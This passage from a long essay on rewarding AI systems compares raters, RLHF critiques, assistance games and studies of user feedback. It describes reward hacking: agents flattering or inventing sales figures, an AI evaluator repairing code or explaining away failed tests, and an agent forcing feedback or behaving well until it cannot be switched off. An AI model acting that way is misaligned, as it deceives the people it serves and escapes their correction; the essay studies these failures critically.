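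AI judges that grade a product by running it can also fail in ways that a person probably wouldn't. The Qwen Team found that their evaluator for long coding projects sometimes repaired the code before grading it and sometimes explained away failed tests. When picking the best of up to four projects, the evaluator agreed with the projects' original tests 57.9% of the time with an early prompt and 67.4% with a later, more detailed one. Agreement fell to 59.6% when the team added still more rules.

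### Extension, evidence and authority

The judges so far differ in what they can see, but a rating can also play different roles. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three of them:

- Extension: the rater applies the system designers' own judgement to cases they have no time to decide. If the designers think that a rating is wrong, they can overrule it.
- Evidence: the rating is a reason to believe something, either a fact about the world or a fact about what a community thinks. Its weight depends on how well placed the rater is to know.
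- Authority: the rating is a reason to act because of who gave it, even if the designers disagree.

The contractors who rated outputs for InstructGPT are Coyne's main example of extension. OpenAI's researchers wrote the instructions, screened applicants partly by whether they agreed with the researchers' own ratings, and said they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

The roles call for different ways of choosing raters and handling disagreement. For a factual question, such as whether a medicine's dosage is correct, developers should choose people who know the answer and can usually treat disagreement as error. If the raters have authority, their disagreement may reflect a real difference that a vote has to settle, and removing those who disagree with the designers would defeat the purpose of asking the raters.

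Coyne argues that a single hired annotator has no authority simply by virtue of the job. He says a group of annotators could gain some if it is a representative sample of the public and the developers agree to be bound by it. A requester's claim to authority comes instead from having a personal stake in the outcome. The owner's own shop, money and summer are at stake, so it is largely up to her to decide what the plan should aim for.

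Applied to the stock plan, the distinction divides the owner's single rating into several judgements of unequal value:

| Question about the plan | Role of the owner's answer | Best-placed judge |
|---|---|---|
| Should the shop close in July? | authority | owner |
| Are these benches right for the shop's style? | authority | owner |
| Does the back room flood in spring? | strong evidence | owner |
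| Will the factory deliver in two weeks? | weak evidence | retail buyer |
| Do the orders fit the budget? | evidence that a check can replace | program |

Her authority doesn't depend on her being right about the consequences. If she wants to close in July, a good plan closes the shop in July, even if the buyer thinks she will lose sales. But if she approves a plan that assumes two-week deliveries, the factory may still take longer. On factual questions like this, her rating is evidence, and developers should weigh it against better evidence.

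A defender of the requester could reply that she is entitled to act on her own forecast, since she bears the loss if it is wrong. That is a good reason for an agent to follow her instructions, but a weaker reason to train on her approval, because training changes the policy for everyone who uses it. If she and many other owners reward optimistic delivery estimates, the policy may also give them to a shop owner who would prefer accurate ones.

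A thumbs-down also doesn't show what the owner was judging. She may dislike the benches, which is for her to decide, or she may wrongly think the forecast is too high. Coyne recommends rating each dimension separately and choosing raters to suit each one. The owner could then rate fit while a buyer rated the delivery times. Coyne acknowledges that this leaves open how to combine conflicting scores, but a single overall rating also depends on how the rater weighs the dimensions, and those weights aren't stated.

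### People who did not make the request

The owner's authority covers her own shop, but her plan also affects other people. Suppose she asks for a plan that saves cash by paying her smallest supplier two months late. The agent writes a good one, and she gives it the highest rating. The supplier, who may struggle to pay his own staff, has no say in the reward. An expert hired to judge the plan by the shop's profits would not protect him either, so the objection applies to any judge who considers only the requester's interests.

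One reply is to separate the decision about which requests a system may fulfil from the judgement of how well it fulfils them. Developers, legislators or a representative group could set the limits, and the requester would judge only work that stayed within them. If the agent declined to plan for late payment, the owner's annoyance would not count against it, as it would if the reward came directly from her reactions.

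The limits also have to stay separate from the owner's score when the reward is calculated. Suppose the owner gives the late-payment plan 9 out of 10 and the best plan that pays on time 7. If the reward subtracts one point for harm to the supplier, the late-payment plan still wins by 8 to 7, and training will favour it. A larger penalty would reverse this result, but if her scores had no upper limit, a high enough score could outweigh any fixed penalty. A rule that excludes late payment removes the plan from the comparison, whatever score she gives it.

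Coyne's distinction also helps decide who should set the limits. He would leave matters of style largely to developers, but he thinks they should seek binding input from the wider community on politically contested questions. Limits that protect third parties seem closer to the contested questions, because the people affected have a stake of their own. Someone must also check whether a plan breaks the limits, and an AI judge doing this could make the same mistakes as one applying a rubric.

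Separate limits work best for harms that a rule can identify in a single request, but many effects on other people are small and depend on what everyone else does. If an agent advises a hundred garden shops to order from the same factory in March, each plan may be acceptable, and each owner may be pleased with her plan when she receives it. The factory could still fall behind on all of their orders, and on those of shops that never used the agent.

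## The argument against maximising anyone's rating

Whether the owner, a retail buyer or an AI judge rates the stock plan, training teaches the policy to raise the judge's score. Some AI safety researchers think this matters more than who the judge is. A rating measures how good the work is, much as an exam mark measures what a student knows. Students can raise their marks by learning the subject, but also by copying. Likewise, doing the task better is only one way to earn a higher rating, and a capable enough system will find others.

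### How the score and the work come apart

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent has ten hours to spend on the owner's plan. An hour of checking facts with suppliers makes the plan one point better and raises her rating by one point. An hour spent on charts and confident wording does not improve the plan but raises her rating by two points. The agent maximises her rating by spending all ten hours on presentation, which raises it by 20 points, compared with 10 for ten hours of checking.

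If the retail buyer rates the plan instead, and gives only half a point for an hour of presentation, the best-scoring policy spends all its time checking. But the buyer can't verify everything either. If the policy later finds that inventing sales figures from "comparable shops" earns three points an hour, it will switch to that. On this view, a better judge's ratings stay reliable under more optimisation, but a stronger policy searches more widely and eventually finds a way to fool that judge too.

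*The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which this happens. Optimising a fixed objective can leave a person arbitrarily worse off if the objective omits something she cares about and what it includes competes for resources with what it omits. In the example, the shared resource is the agent's ten hours. It could also be the owner's cash, if she rates plans by how well stocked the shop looks in June and forgets the winter rent.

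The system doesn't need to intend any of this. As Hadfield-Menell points out, it never observes the true goal, so it cannot detect the gap it is exploiting. Better AI doesn't fix the problem, because a more capable system is better at exploiting the gap.

### Is human feedback an advance?

Ajeya Cotra makes the argument in a call for research proposals, but she grants that some measurements are much safer than others. She says the easiest way for a very capable model to maximise a simple metric such as quarterly profit might be to steal, or to manipulate whoever keeps the accounts. It seems significantly safer to her if people inspect each action and rate how good it is likely to be, all things considered. They would mark down blatant theft, and they could reward the model for explaining why an action would help.

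Cotra worries about actions too complex for the raters to understand, such as a web of financial contracts that amounts to theft. The raters could penalise everything they don't understand, but the model would then be far less useful and might lose out to models trained on profit. She therefore argues for improving human feedback, since neither profit nor unaided human judgement is good enough.

Others doubt that human feedback was much of an advance on outer alignment, the problem of finding a reward that would produce the intended behaviour if a system maximised it. One participant in the forum thread *Don't you think RLHF solves outer alignment* estimated that RLHF solves 80% of the problem. *Compendium of problems with RLHF* says its author also once thought RLHF was a fairly good solution, but gives this as an example of how easily the method confuses people.

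Defenders cite the backflip, a task that human choices specified well after a formula had specified it badly. Critics answer that, by this standard, fitting a model with robot arms "solves" the alignment problem of folding towels. They see RLHF as a reward button, which is the oldest idea in reinforcement learning and the way people train animals, and they object that it leaves open when anyone should press the button. The defenders' better reply is that rewards learned from people can withstand more optimisation than earlier hand-written rewards, most of which worked only in settings like board games, where it was hard for anything to go badly wrong.

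The two sides also argued about the raters. One critic described them as crowd workers who think for a few seconds. A developer of WebGPT, an OpenAI model that answered questions with citations from the web, objected that its raters had a 17-page manual and spent an average of ten minutes on each comparison. The critic conceded this large error but said that it barely changed his conclusion. His reply illustrates the view that the choice of rater is secondary, because if the eventual failure comes from maximising a measurement, a rater who takes a hundred times as long only postpones it.

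Postponing the point at which optimisation makes a rating unreliable may still be very useful. A shop owner, for example, needs a rating that stays reliable for the agent she is using this year. One defender of RLHF thought the main question was whether improved feedback could stay reliable under enough optimisation for AI systems to automate most of the remaining safety research. The critic replied by disputing that RLHF was an advance on earlier rewards.

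It is harder to know when a rating has failed. Developers find flaws in a reward by looking at what the policy does and deciding that something is wrong, which is also a human judgement of the output. If flawed output looks good to the developers as well as the raters, the flaw survives every round of repairs. The owner will notice in June that she has no parasols, and next year's training can correct for that, but it can't correct for the customers who looked for one and left, because nobody will report those visits.

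### Does a policy pursue its reward?

One objection to the measurement argument is that it misdescribes training. A reward adjusts the policy, but doesn't guarantee that the policy will come to treat high reward as its goal. If a developer penalises a system whenever she catches it lying, the system might become honest in general, or it might learn a narrower rule or something stranger. Critics therefore think the useful question is which habits a set of ratings builds, and that it doesn't matter much whether the ratings would be safe to maximise.

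This is right about what a policy aims at, but the ten-hour example doesn't depend on aims. Training strengthens whatever scores well, so if the policy invents sales figures even occasionally and this scores higher than honest checking, training makes it more common, whether or not the policy represents the rating at all.

How often this happens depends on how hard developers optimise. Ordinary RLHF already stops short of full maximisation because of its drift penalty. Ratings collected while a policy is too weak to exploit them could build good habits, but the argument alone doesn't establish whether those habits would last once the policy is stronger.

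### Satisfaction as the top-level goal

Some researchers would train agents on the consequences of their actions and leave the requester to correct the measure of success. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) object to what they call human prejudgement, in which a rater scores an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover strategies that its raters fail to appreciate. They prefer signals from the environment, such as sales, exam results or heart rate. A person's report can also be one of these signals if it comes afterwards, so someone who has eaten a cake is a better source than an expert who has only read the recipe.

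No single signal suits every request, so they sketch a reward with two levels. At the lower level, a neural network takes the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input, and combines signals from the environment into a reward that fits the user's goal. For "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken. At the upper level, the user reports how satisfied she is, and these reports adjust the combination. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

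For the garden shop, the lower level might combine revenue, unsold stock and cash in the bank. If the agent raised revenue with discounts that made the shop look downmarket, the owner would say she was unhappy and the network would give revenue less weight. Silver and Sutton argue that this could correct a bad reward before it did serious damage, though they add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

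The proposal keeps the requester's rating but moves it up a level. Silver and Sutton accept in a footnote that the user's feedback can be seen as the single reward that the whole system maximises, so the measurement argument still applies. A combination that pleased the owner without helping the shop would win at the upper level, just as a flattering plan does in ordinary RLHF.

Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, takes this argument further. If the reward counts steps on a wearable tracker, a capable agent could strap the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward includes the user's feedback, the agent could force her to give good feedback. He reads the upper level as a way of choosing among many possible rewards, say by setting weights on 100 signals. If all of those rewards would be dangerous for a powerful agent to maximise, a cleverer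 way of choosing among them doesn't help.

Byrnes also expects the usual method of correction to fail eventually. Developers now train an agent, watch what it does, and change the reward if they dislike the result. He thinks this works well and will keep working for some time, but only until an agent can foresee that its developers will intervene and can plan around them, for instance by behaving well until they can no longer switch it off.

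The claim about "every one of those rewards" probably doesn't hold for an agent that can only write a stock plan. Such an agent can't force the owner to do anything, and some weightings of revenue, stock and cash would probably serve her well. Byrnes is writing about far more capable agents that act freely in the world over years. Silver and Sutton are too, so they can't answer him by pointing to a modest one. Shortening the agent's horizon to the next hour would give it less reason to interfere with the user, but would also give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

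One fix raised in the discussion of Byrnes's post is for the user to withhold the reward until she is sure she won't regret giving it, and to be able to undo it if she does. This addresses plans that merely sound good. But it gives the agent far fewer rewards to learn from, and it protects the user only until the agent can take control of the button.

### Feedback as evidence about a hidden goal

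Researchers have proposed several ways to use the requester's judgement without maximising her unaided rating. The most developed is the assistance game, a model in which a person and a system share a goal that only the person knows. The system tries to achieve the goal and learns about it from what she does. It treats her praise as evidence about the goal, with no value in itself.

Suppose the system thinks a plan is as likely to be good as bad. It expects the owner to praise a good plan with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.6, since she misses many faults. When she praises the plan, Bayes' rule gives

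$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{praise}) = \frac{0.5 \times 0.9}{0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.6} = 0.60$$

Now suppose the agent adds flattery to the plan, which raises the two probabilities to 0.95 and 0.90. The same calculation gives 0.51, so her praise gives the system almost no information.

| | Plain plan | Plan with flattery |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of praise if the plan is good | 0.90 | 0.95 |
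| Chance of praise if the plan is bad | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| Overall chance of praise | 75% | 92.5% |
| Belief that a praised plan is good | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Share of bad plans she catches | 40% | 10% |

A policy trained to maximise praise would learn to flatter, because flattery raises the praise rate from 75% to 92.5%. In an assistance game, where the objective is for the shop to do well, flattery is a loss because it makes the owner much worse at telling the system when a plan is bad.

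Hadfield-Menell demonstrates formally that uncertainty also gives the system a reason to ask for supervision. At a belief of 0.60, the praised plan still has a 40% chance of being bad, so it is worth asking the owner to check the delivery times again before she orders anything. A system that took her praise as the goal would have no reason to point out a fault.

The person can also help by choosing feedback for what it teaches the system. An owner who knows that the system is learning might reject an otherwise decent plan to show that the July closure matters. Hadfield-Menell found that such teaching can be far more efficient than having the system imitate what the person does. But it works only if the system interprets her signals as she intends. For example, she might give three stars to mean "fine, but move the cushions", while the system takes them to mean "start again". In one of Hadfield-Menell's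 models, a person tells an assistant which of several options to pick while she is still learning which is best. The pair can learn as well as possible if they have agreed on a code, but they can do arbitrarily badly if the assistant decodes her signals wrongly.

The update in the table has the same weakness. A system can calculate the 0.51 only with information about how much its flattery has changed her behaviour. A system that kept assuming 0.9 and 0.6 would still assign a probability of 0.60 to the plan being good each time she praised it, and would treat the higher praise rate as evidence that its plans were improving.

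### Telling goals from mistakes

Estimating those probabilities, such as the 60% chance that the owner praises a bad plan, requires knowing which plans are bad for her. That depends on the goal the system has to infer.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that observing a person's behaviour is not enough to infer her goals. They treat behaviour as the result of both her goals and the way she turns them into choices, and only the behaviour can be observed. For any behaviour and any set of goals, some account of how she chooses will make the two fit.

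Suppose the owner approves a plan that relies on two-week deliveries. She may want parasols in June and be wrong about how fast the factory delivers, or she may not mind running out. She may even want the shop to fail and be very bad at making it fail. The last explanation is absurd, but it fits her behaviour perfectly, because someone who always picks the best plan by one standard makes the same choices as someone who holds the opposite standard and always picks the worst. Asking her doesn't settle the question, since her answer is also behaviour that needs interpreting.

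Scientists usually deal with this sort of ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann showed that simplicity doesn't help here, because some of the absurd explanations are about as simple as any explanation can be. More data from the same person doesn't help either. The theorem therefore describes a harder problem than telling private standards from careless labelling, where repeated ratings can at least help.

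Still, people work out one another's goals all the time by making assumptions. They assume, for example, that most shop owners want their shops to survive, and that most people who approve a late delivery schedule haven't noticed that it is late. The theorem allows such assumptions to be built into a system, but somebody has to choose them, and the same ratings will imply different goals under different assumptions. The Bradley–Terry formula already assumes that mistakes are random, so a system using it would treat a consistent mistake about delivery times as a preference for late parasols.

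Hadfield-Menell studied a robot that uses what it has learned of a person's preferences to decide whether to follow her orders. The robot can do better than simple obedience only if it sometimes disobeys. But if its model omits something she cares about, it keeps making mistakes however long it watches her.

### Predicting the verdict

In another design, a model predicts the requester's eventual judgement but gets no reward for bringing that judgement about. Under a detailed 2026 proposal, developers would train a model to predict text and then to answer questions, including some whose answers nobody yet knew, such as the temperature four months ahead. They would then describe the situation and the person's values to the model and ask for the best action. The model would answer with the action it predicts people will consider best in hindsight.

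The safety of the design depends on the model only predicting, and the design's author suggests a way to test this. The tester tells the model that if it answers "yes", the tester will put the queen of hearts on the table, and that if it answers "no", the tester will put down a random card. The tester then asks whether the card will be a heart. Answering "yes" guarantees a heart, so a model that chose its answers to be proved right would say "yes". The author expects a plain predictor to say "no", because most cards aren't hearts. The test is meant to check the training method, using a model of roughly human ability, because a much more capable model might recognise the test and pass it deliberately.

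The author concedes that a prediction can change the judgement it predicts. For example, plan X might be good for the shop, while plan Y is bad but comes with reports so persuasive that by September the owner will be convinced it was the right choice. If the model answers "Y", she follows Y, and her later verdict proves the model correct. Answering "X" would also have been correct. Accuracy therefore doesn't favour either answer, and the author isn't sure which a model would choose.

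The suggested remedy is to train on examples of this kind, such as a game that the model could win by exploiting a bug, with the honest action as the right answer. Earlier versions of the model and a human reviewer would have to agree on each new example, because a slightly misaligned model checking its own training data could drift further with every version. None of this has experimental support, and the full design needs learning methods that its author calls unsolved.

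A related idea is to predict the verdict the owner would have given if the agent had not influenced her. That removes plan Y's advantage if someone can model an uninfluenced owner, but building that model brings back the problem of choosing assumptions. The predicted verdict would also still include her honest mistakes. The 2026 proposal assumes a small gap between what people judge best in hindsight and what is best. For a shop owner who has seen one cold summer under one plan, that gap could be large.

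### Helping the requester to judge

AI-assisted evaluation is less of a departure, because the policy may still train on the requester's rating. Other AI systems first help her understand what she is rating. The 2018 programme for learning from users' judgements already included such assistants. Leike (2024) reported the results of his team's experiments with them at OpenAI in a talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

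In one experiment, people inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and recorded what they had done. The team then trained a critic model to point out flaws. The critic missed significantly fewer bugs than ChatGPT did, though the test used the same kind of planted bugs as the training. The more important test was whether the critic helped people judge if code was correct without running it. People were more accurate on average with its help, but the difference was not statistically significant. Leike hoped that a stronger critic would give a clearer result.

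In a second experiment, the team trained the system that does the work to make its work easier to check. They trained an honest model to solve school maths problems correctly and a dishonest one to solve them wrongly, and trained both to convince a small verifier model that their solutions were right. The verifier learned to tell the right solutions from the wrong ones. As training went on, people who had 45 seconds per problem became quicker and more accurate at judging the honest model's solutions. When the team trained a model only to get the right answer, people became less accurate at judging its work. But training the honest model to be easy to check also made it solve clearly fewer problems than it could have.

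Critics object that training a helper also requires a trustworthy signal. If people can't tell good plans from bad, they may not be able to tell a helpful criticism from a plausible one, and a helper trained on their approval will learn to sound helpful. Protecting people from being fooled would also have to be easier than fooling them in nearly every case, because strong optimisation will lead a policy to the exceptions.

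Leike's experiments suggest a partial answer. The maths problems had known solutions, and the people who planted bugs knew where the bugs were, so neither helper had to rely on a rater's impression of which output was better. A developer could do the same with stock plans by changing a six-week delivery to two weeks and rewarding the helper for finding the change. Leike warns that it is hard to make planted flaws resemble natural ones, so a helper could learn to spot altered delivery times and still miss a forecast that counts Easter twice. The developer must also know that the change makes the plan worse. That is easy for delivery times, but a developer can't plant a bench that is wrong for the shop without first asking the owner which benches are right.

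## Does a requester's feedback contain information other judges lack?

The owner knows which benches suit her shop, and a developer can find out only by asking her. The case for using her feedback as the reward depends on how often people's feedback contains such knowledge and whether another judge could have supplied it. Since 2024, several research groups have studied these questions using the replies people send to AI systems during ordinary use.

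A reply can contain information about fit, in the two-rater model's sense, as when the owner mentions the July closure. It can also identify a fault in quality, such as last year's prices on the order sheet. The retail buyer could have found that fault too, but the owner may be the first person to use the sheet.

### Half a million rounds of coding work

The largest experiment is the Qwen Team's study of senior engineers and their coding assistant, in *The Verification Horizon*. It covered 125,528 work sessions containing 535,737 rounds, each with one message from an engineer and the assistant's full response. The AI judge labelled the engineers' messages, excluding opening requests, as 76.6% neutral, 20.0% negative and 3.5% positive. Satisfied engineers mostly moved on to the next task without comment. Of the complaints, 56.6% were about errors in carrying out the work and 21.1% were about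 misunderstood requests.

The judge had to base each label on the engineer's message alone, so if an engineer was happy with broken code, the label was positive. "OK" counted as approval if the engineer went on to use the result, but as neutral if it only introduced a new task. An error message pasted from the assistant's code normally counted as a rejection. A reply that mixed praise with a complaint about an error was negative, and an ambiguous one was neutral.

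The team also set rules for using the judge's separate opinion on whether feedback is fair. They forbid using undeserved approval, which they call "dangerous", as a positive example, and they recommend giving undeserved complaints less weight or discarding them. The judge found 98.9% of the engineers' evaluations reasonable and flagged about 0.8% of the complaints as unfair.

These figures are weak evidence that the feedback is reliable, though the team treats them as support. The judge read each complaint before deciding whether it was fair and saw only a summary of the assistant's commands, so it may often have accepted the engineer's account. Its agreement also doesn't show that it would have found the same faults without the engineer's help.

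The team compared three ways of training on these sessions. Plain fine-tuning taught the model to imitate every response, whatever its label. A second method gave approved responses slightly more weight and rejected ones slightly less. The third, Span-KTO, adapts the KTO method to raise the probability of approved responses and lower that of rejected ones. For each response *S*, it adds up how much more likely the model has become to write each token (a word or part of a word) than it was at the start:

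$$r(S) = \sum_{t \in S} \log \frac{\pi(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_t)}$$

It then compares *r* with *z*, a running average of recent values, and computes a loss:

$$\text{approved: } -\sigma\big(\beta(r - z)\big) \qquad\qquad \text{rejected: } -\lambda\,\sigma\big(-\beta(r - z)\big)$$

The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, β sets how strongly the model responds to a label, and λ sets how much rejections count. Suppose *r* is 30, *z* is 10, β is 0.01 and λ is 1. The loss is −0.55 if the engineer approved the response and −0.45 if the engineer rejected it. Training lowers the loss by making an approved response more likely or a rejected one less likely. The model learns from neutral responses by ordinary imitation.

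Span-KTO scored highest on all five benchmarks. Compared with plain fine-tuning, it raised the score on SWE-bench Verified from 54.2% to 59.8%, and on Aone-bench, an internal benchmark, from 14.8% to 28.1%. The team chose β partly using results from SWE-bench Verified and two of the other benchmarks, which probably inflates the result a little. But the two β settings they rejected still beat plain fine-tuning on SWE-bench Verified, scoring 56.35% and 57.60%.

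The reweighting method showed that the engineers had rejected a lot of useful work. When the team gave rejected responses no weight, the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. A weight of 0.8 raised it to 44.4%. This makes sense if engineers often reject a long response because of one detail, since most of it is still worth imitating.

The engineers' reactions improved training beyond what the model learned from imitating the sessions. But the team did not try another judge's labels on the same rounds, so the experiment doesn't show that other judges lacked the same information. An AI judge could have rated the responses with the engineers' replies removed, or other senior engineers could have reviewed them. If those labels had produced the same gains, the engineers' feedback would have been a convenient source of information but not a unique one.

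The team also measured outcomes by benchmark scores rather than by the engineers' opinions of the new model. The tasks in SWE-bench Verified come from other people's projects, so knowing what these particular engineers wanted could hardly have helped. The gain there probably came from what their replies revealed about good coding in general, which they could recognise as experts. The larger gain on the internal benchmark might reflect company conventions that an outsider wouldn't know, but the team did not test this.

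### Praise for the wrong reasons

Members of the public give messier feedback. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied two collections of conversations. WildChat comes from a service that gave people free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for their chat logs. LMSYS comes from a website where people try out and compare models. The researchers labelled every user message after the opening request in 109 conversations. More than half of the messages in later turns contained feedback, most of it negative.

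The praise was often misleading. In LMSYS, the requests that led to praise were of lower quality than a random sample. Many were attempts to get around the model's safety rules, in which users praised the model to encourage it to continue with a harmful task. In WildChat, by contrast, the best-written requests were among those that earned praise. Complaints seemed more informative. Fewer than 3% of responses were refusals, at about the same rate whether or not users complained, so most complaints were not simply annoyance at being refused.

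Some of the noise came from GPT-4o-mini, which identified the feedback in users' replies. On the fully labelled conversations, it found only 35.9% of the feedback, and only 61.1% of what it flagged was feedback. Two of the researchers agreed with each other much better (kappa 0.70). A signal can therefore look noisy because a model detects it poorly, even if the users were clear.

Liu and colleagues found that training a model toward praised responses and away from criticised ones can make it worse. They also had a stronger model revise each criticised answer in light of the complaint, then trained on the revisions. This helped on MTBench, a set of short questions written by people, but not on the longer and more complex requests in WildBench.

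They also compared these revisions with answers that the stronger model wrote from the original request alone. A reward model preferred the revision in only 19% of the LMSYS cases when it wasn't shown the complaint, and in 48% when it was. Much of the revisions' apparent weakness therefore came from scoring them without the request in the user's complaint, but even with the complaint included, they did no better than fresh answers. The complaint wasn't the only difference, though, because the revising model was also shown the weaker model's answer, which may have been a poor place to start.

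### Are the judges at fault?

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, reply that the feedback is useful and that the usual way of evaluating it hides this. They asked a model to revise a flawed answer once with the user's feedback and once without. Another model, which saw the feedback, then judged whether each revision had fixed the issue.

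In 1,000 cases from real conversations, a large model's revision fixed the issue 89% of the time when the model saw the feedback and 70% when it didn't. For a small model, the figures were 53% and 26%. An AI judge then compared the two revisions without seeing the feedback. In the cases where only the revision made with feedback had fixed the issue, the judge preferred that revision 34% of the time for the large model and 54% for the small one. A developer who relied on this judge would conclude that the feedback had made the large model's answers worse.

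To find out why, the researchers planted errors in good answers to 500 difficult requests, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential step. They then had the large model judge the small model's revisions. The large model was worse at recognising repairs it couldn't have made by itself, choosing the correct revision 72.2% of the time when it had needed feedback to fix the error and 87.7% when it hadn't. Revisions made without feedback also changed style more often, and the large model seemed to favour polish. It chose the original answer over a copy with a planted error at least 96.6% of the time, so it could usually detect the error when little else differed.

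*WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to find replies in WildChat that had dissatisfied users, summarise what each user wanted and write a new answer to match. This produced 20,281 pairs, each with a new answer and the one the user had criticised. GPT-4 then judged a sample of 500 pairs and often failed to prefer the new answer when it didn't have the summary. With the summary as a checklist, it preferred the new answer more than 70% of the time. This shows that the judge had lacked information about the user. It is weaker evidence that the new answers were better, because the checklist came from the same feedback that had guided the writing.

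### How well the reply holds up

When errors were planted, the feedback described a known fault, so addressing it repaired the answer. In real conversations, an answer counted as "fixed" as long as the revision did what the user asked, which Don-Yehiya and colleagues call an approximation. A model that has read a complaint will naturally address it more often than one that hasn't. If the owner wrongly complained that her forecast was too high, a plan with a lower forecast would count as fixed.

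People also often disagreed with the model that decided what was fixed. The kappa between human and model verdicts was 0.81 for planted errors, but only 0.24 for 63 real cases. Kappa can be low despite high agreement when nearly every case gets the same verdict, but the model judged only about 60% of real revisions fixed across the whole experiment. If the 63 cases had the same mix and the human annotators said "fixed" equally often, they would have agreed with the model about 64% of the time, against 52% by chance. The model's verdicts also determined which cases counted as the judge's mistakes, so the 34% and 54% are uncertain too.

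The test with planted errors gives firmer evidence, but its result is less dramatic. When only the revision made with feedback fixed the error, the judge preferred that revision 54.6% of the time for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. So AI judges do miss real corrections, especially when the error is hard for them to find. But the "user" in this test was the model that had planted the error, so its feedback was always right.

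The choice of real cases matters more for the requester's claim. The researchers kept only the 47.9% of feedback that a model classified as improving the answer for anyone who asked the same question. In one of their examples, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan. Dropping such feedback is sensible when training a model for everyone, but it removes the clearest cases of a requester knowing something that no other judge could know. The remaining feedback mostly points out factual errors, faulty logic or missing information, and an expert could often have given the same feedback.

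The reply therefore shows that users notice faults current AI judges miss, but it doesn't compare users with human experts. It explains why a judge who couldn't see the complaint chose so few of the revisions in the 2025 study, but not why a judge who could see it chose only 48%. Don-Yehiya and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to training, but they tested only revisions and didn't train a model on the feedback.

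### Learning from public conversations

In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), Jin, Xu and colleagues at Meta trained on user feedback from WildChat conversations in two ways. In the first, a small Llama model rewrote an answer to take account of the user's complaint, and training taught it to prefer the rewrite to the original. In the second, a reward model read a persona, a summary of the user's preferences drawn from past conversations, and then scored 64 possible answers to a request. Training then favoured the highest-scoring answer over the lowest.

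Each method had a control without the user's information. In the control for the rewrites, the model wrote new answers without seeing the complaint or the old answer. The control for the persona method used the same kind of reward model without the persona.

| Training method | Personalisation | Simulated user's verdict | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrites from scratch | 52.5 | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
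| Rewrites guided by complaints | 54.6 | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |
| Rewards without persona | 52.7 | 47.9 | 77.0 | 64.4 |
| Rewards with persona | 61.0 | 51.3 | 77.9 | 64.3 |

For the first two measures, an AI judge read the user's earlier conversations and compared the model's answers with ChatGPT's original ones. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard are standard tests whose judges know nothing about a particular user. The users' information added between 2 and 8 points on the first two measures and almost nothing on the standard tests. The two-rater model would predict this result if the feedback mostly conveyed fit.

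The evidence has some weaknesses. The AI judge summarised each user's preferences from past conversations, much as the training did, so it may have scored the trained models higher because its summaries resembled those used in training. Jin and colleagues also recruited ten people, who preferred the two trained models to the starting model in 72.6% and 74.0% of comparisons. But the recruits stood in for the original users and didn't compare the trained models with the controls. The users' complaints were about ChatGPT's answers, which the researchers replaced with Llama's before training, so some complaints may not have fitted the new answers.

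Most of the improvement from the complaint-guided rewrites also depended on other judges, the reward models that filtered them. The model gained 23.4 points on the user-based evaluation and 17.7 on the standard tests with filtering, but only 2.5 and 3.3 without it. The filters removed rewrites that scored lower than the original answers, along with other low-quality examples. Jin and colleagues report problems including harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier request.

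They also reported an average gain from 26.5% to 31.8% on four reasoning benchmarks, but the feedback in this test came from simulated users rather than real requesters. The simulated users pointed to the faulty step in a maths solution, using labels that human annotators had already provided. The result shows that pointing to an error can help even without giving the answer, provided that the source of the feedback knows where the error is.

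### Turning the public's reactions into a reward model

In *WILDREWARD*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) used people's replies in WildChat as ratings. An AI model sorted the replies by satisfaction, from explicit rejection to explicit approval. The researchers dropped the unclear ones and trained a reward model on the remaining 186,000 examples, rated on a four-point scale. For each response, the reward model estimates the chances that the user's rating is above 1, above 2 and above 3. The reward is 1 plus the sum of these chances, which equals the predicted average rating. For example, chances of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.1 give a reward of 2.6.

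The larger version was better than eight conventional reward models at some tasks and worse at others. It scored 69.7% on the hard part of RM-Bench, which tests whether a judge can ignore length and style, while the best conventional model scored 62.8%. On RewardBench, a broader test, it scored 86.0%, while the best conventional model scored 95.1%. It was slightly better at recognising correct answers in another test, but slightly worse at predicting human preferences. Peng and colleagues suggest that real users tend to complain about long answers that are wrong, which would teach a reward model not to favour answers for their length.

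Training with WildReward also raised a Llama model's average on six benchmarks from 58.1% to 62.6%, compared with 60.4% for a conventional reward model called ArmoRM. But WildReward started from a Qwen3 model, while the conventional reward models started from others, such as Llama 3 and Gemma 2, so part of its advantage may come from the starting model. A fairer test would train the same Qwen3 model on annotators' comparisons.

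With the amount of data held constant, Peng and colleagues got a better reward model when the data came from ten times as many people, and Jin and colleagues got better results from 1,268 users than from ten. These findings favour collecting ratings from a wide range of users, but they don't show that each user is the best judge of her own task. A reward model that averages over thousands of people could learn what those people have in common and lose what is particular to each.

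A very small number of misleading complaints had a large effect. Users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a harmful request. Peng and colleagues had an AI judge check the complaints about refusals, and it corrected about 572 labels, or 0.3% of the dataset. Without these corrections, the smaller reward model's score for preferring a refusal to a harmful answer fell from 90.4% to 28.5%. Its score for preferring a helpful answer when the request was harmless rose from 72.0% to 97.0%, which suggests that it had learned to penalize refusals in general. The complaints showed clearly what users wanted, but another judge had to decide whether they should have it.

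### Corrections and ratings

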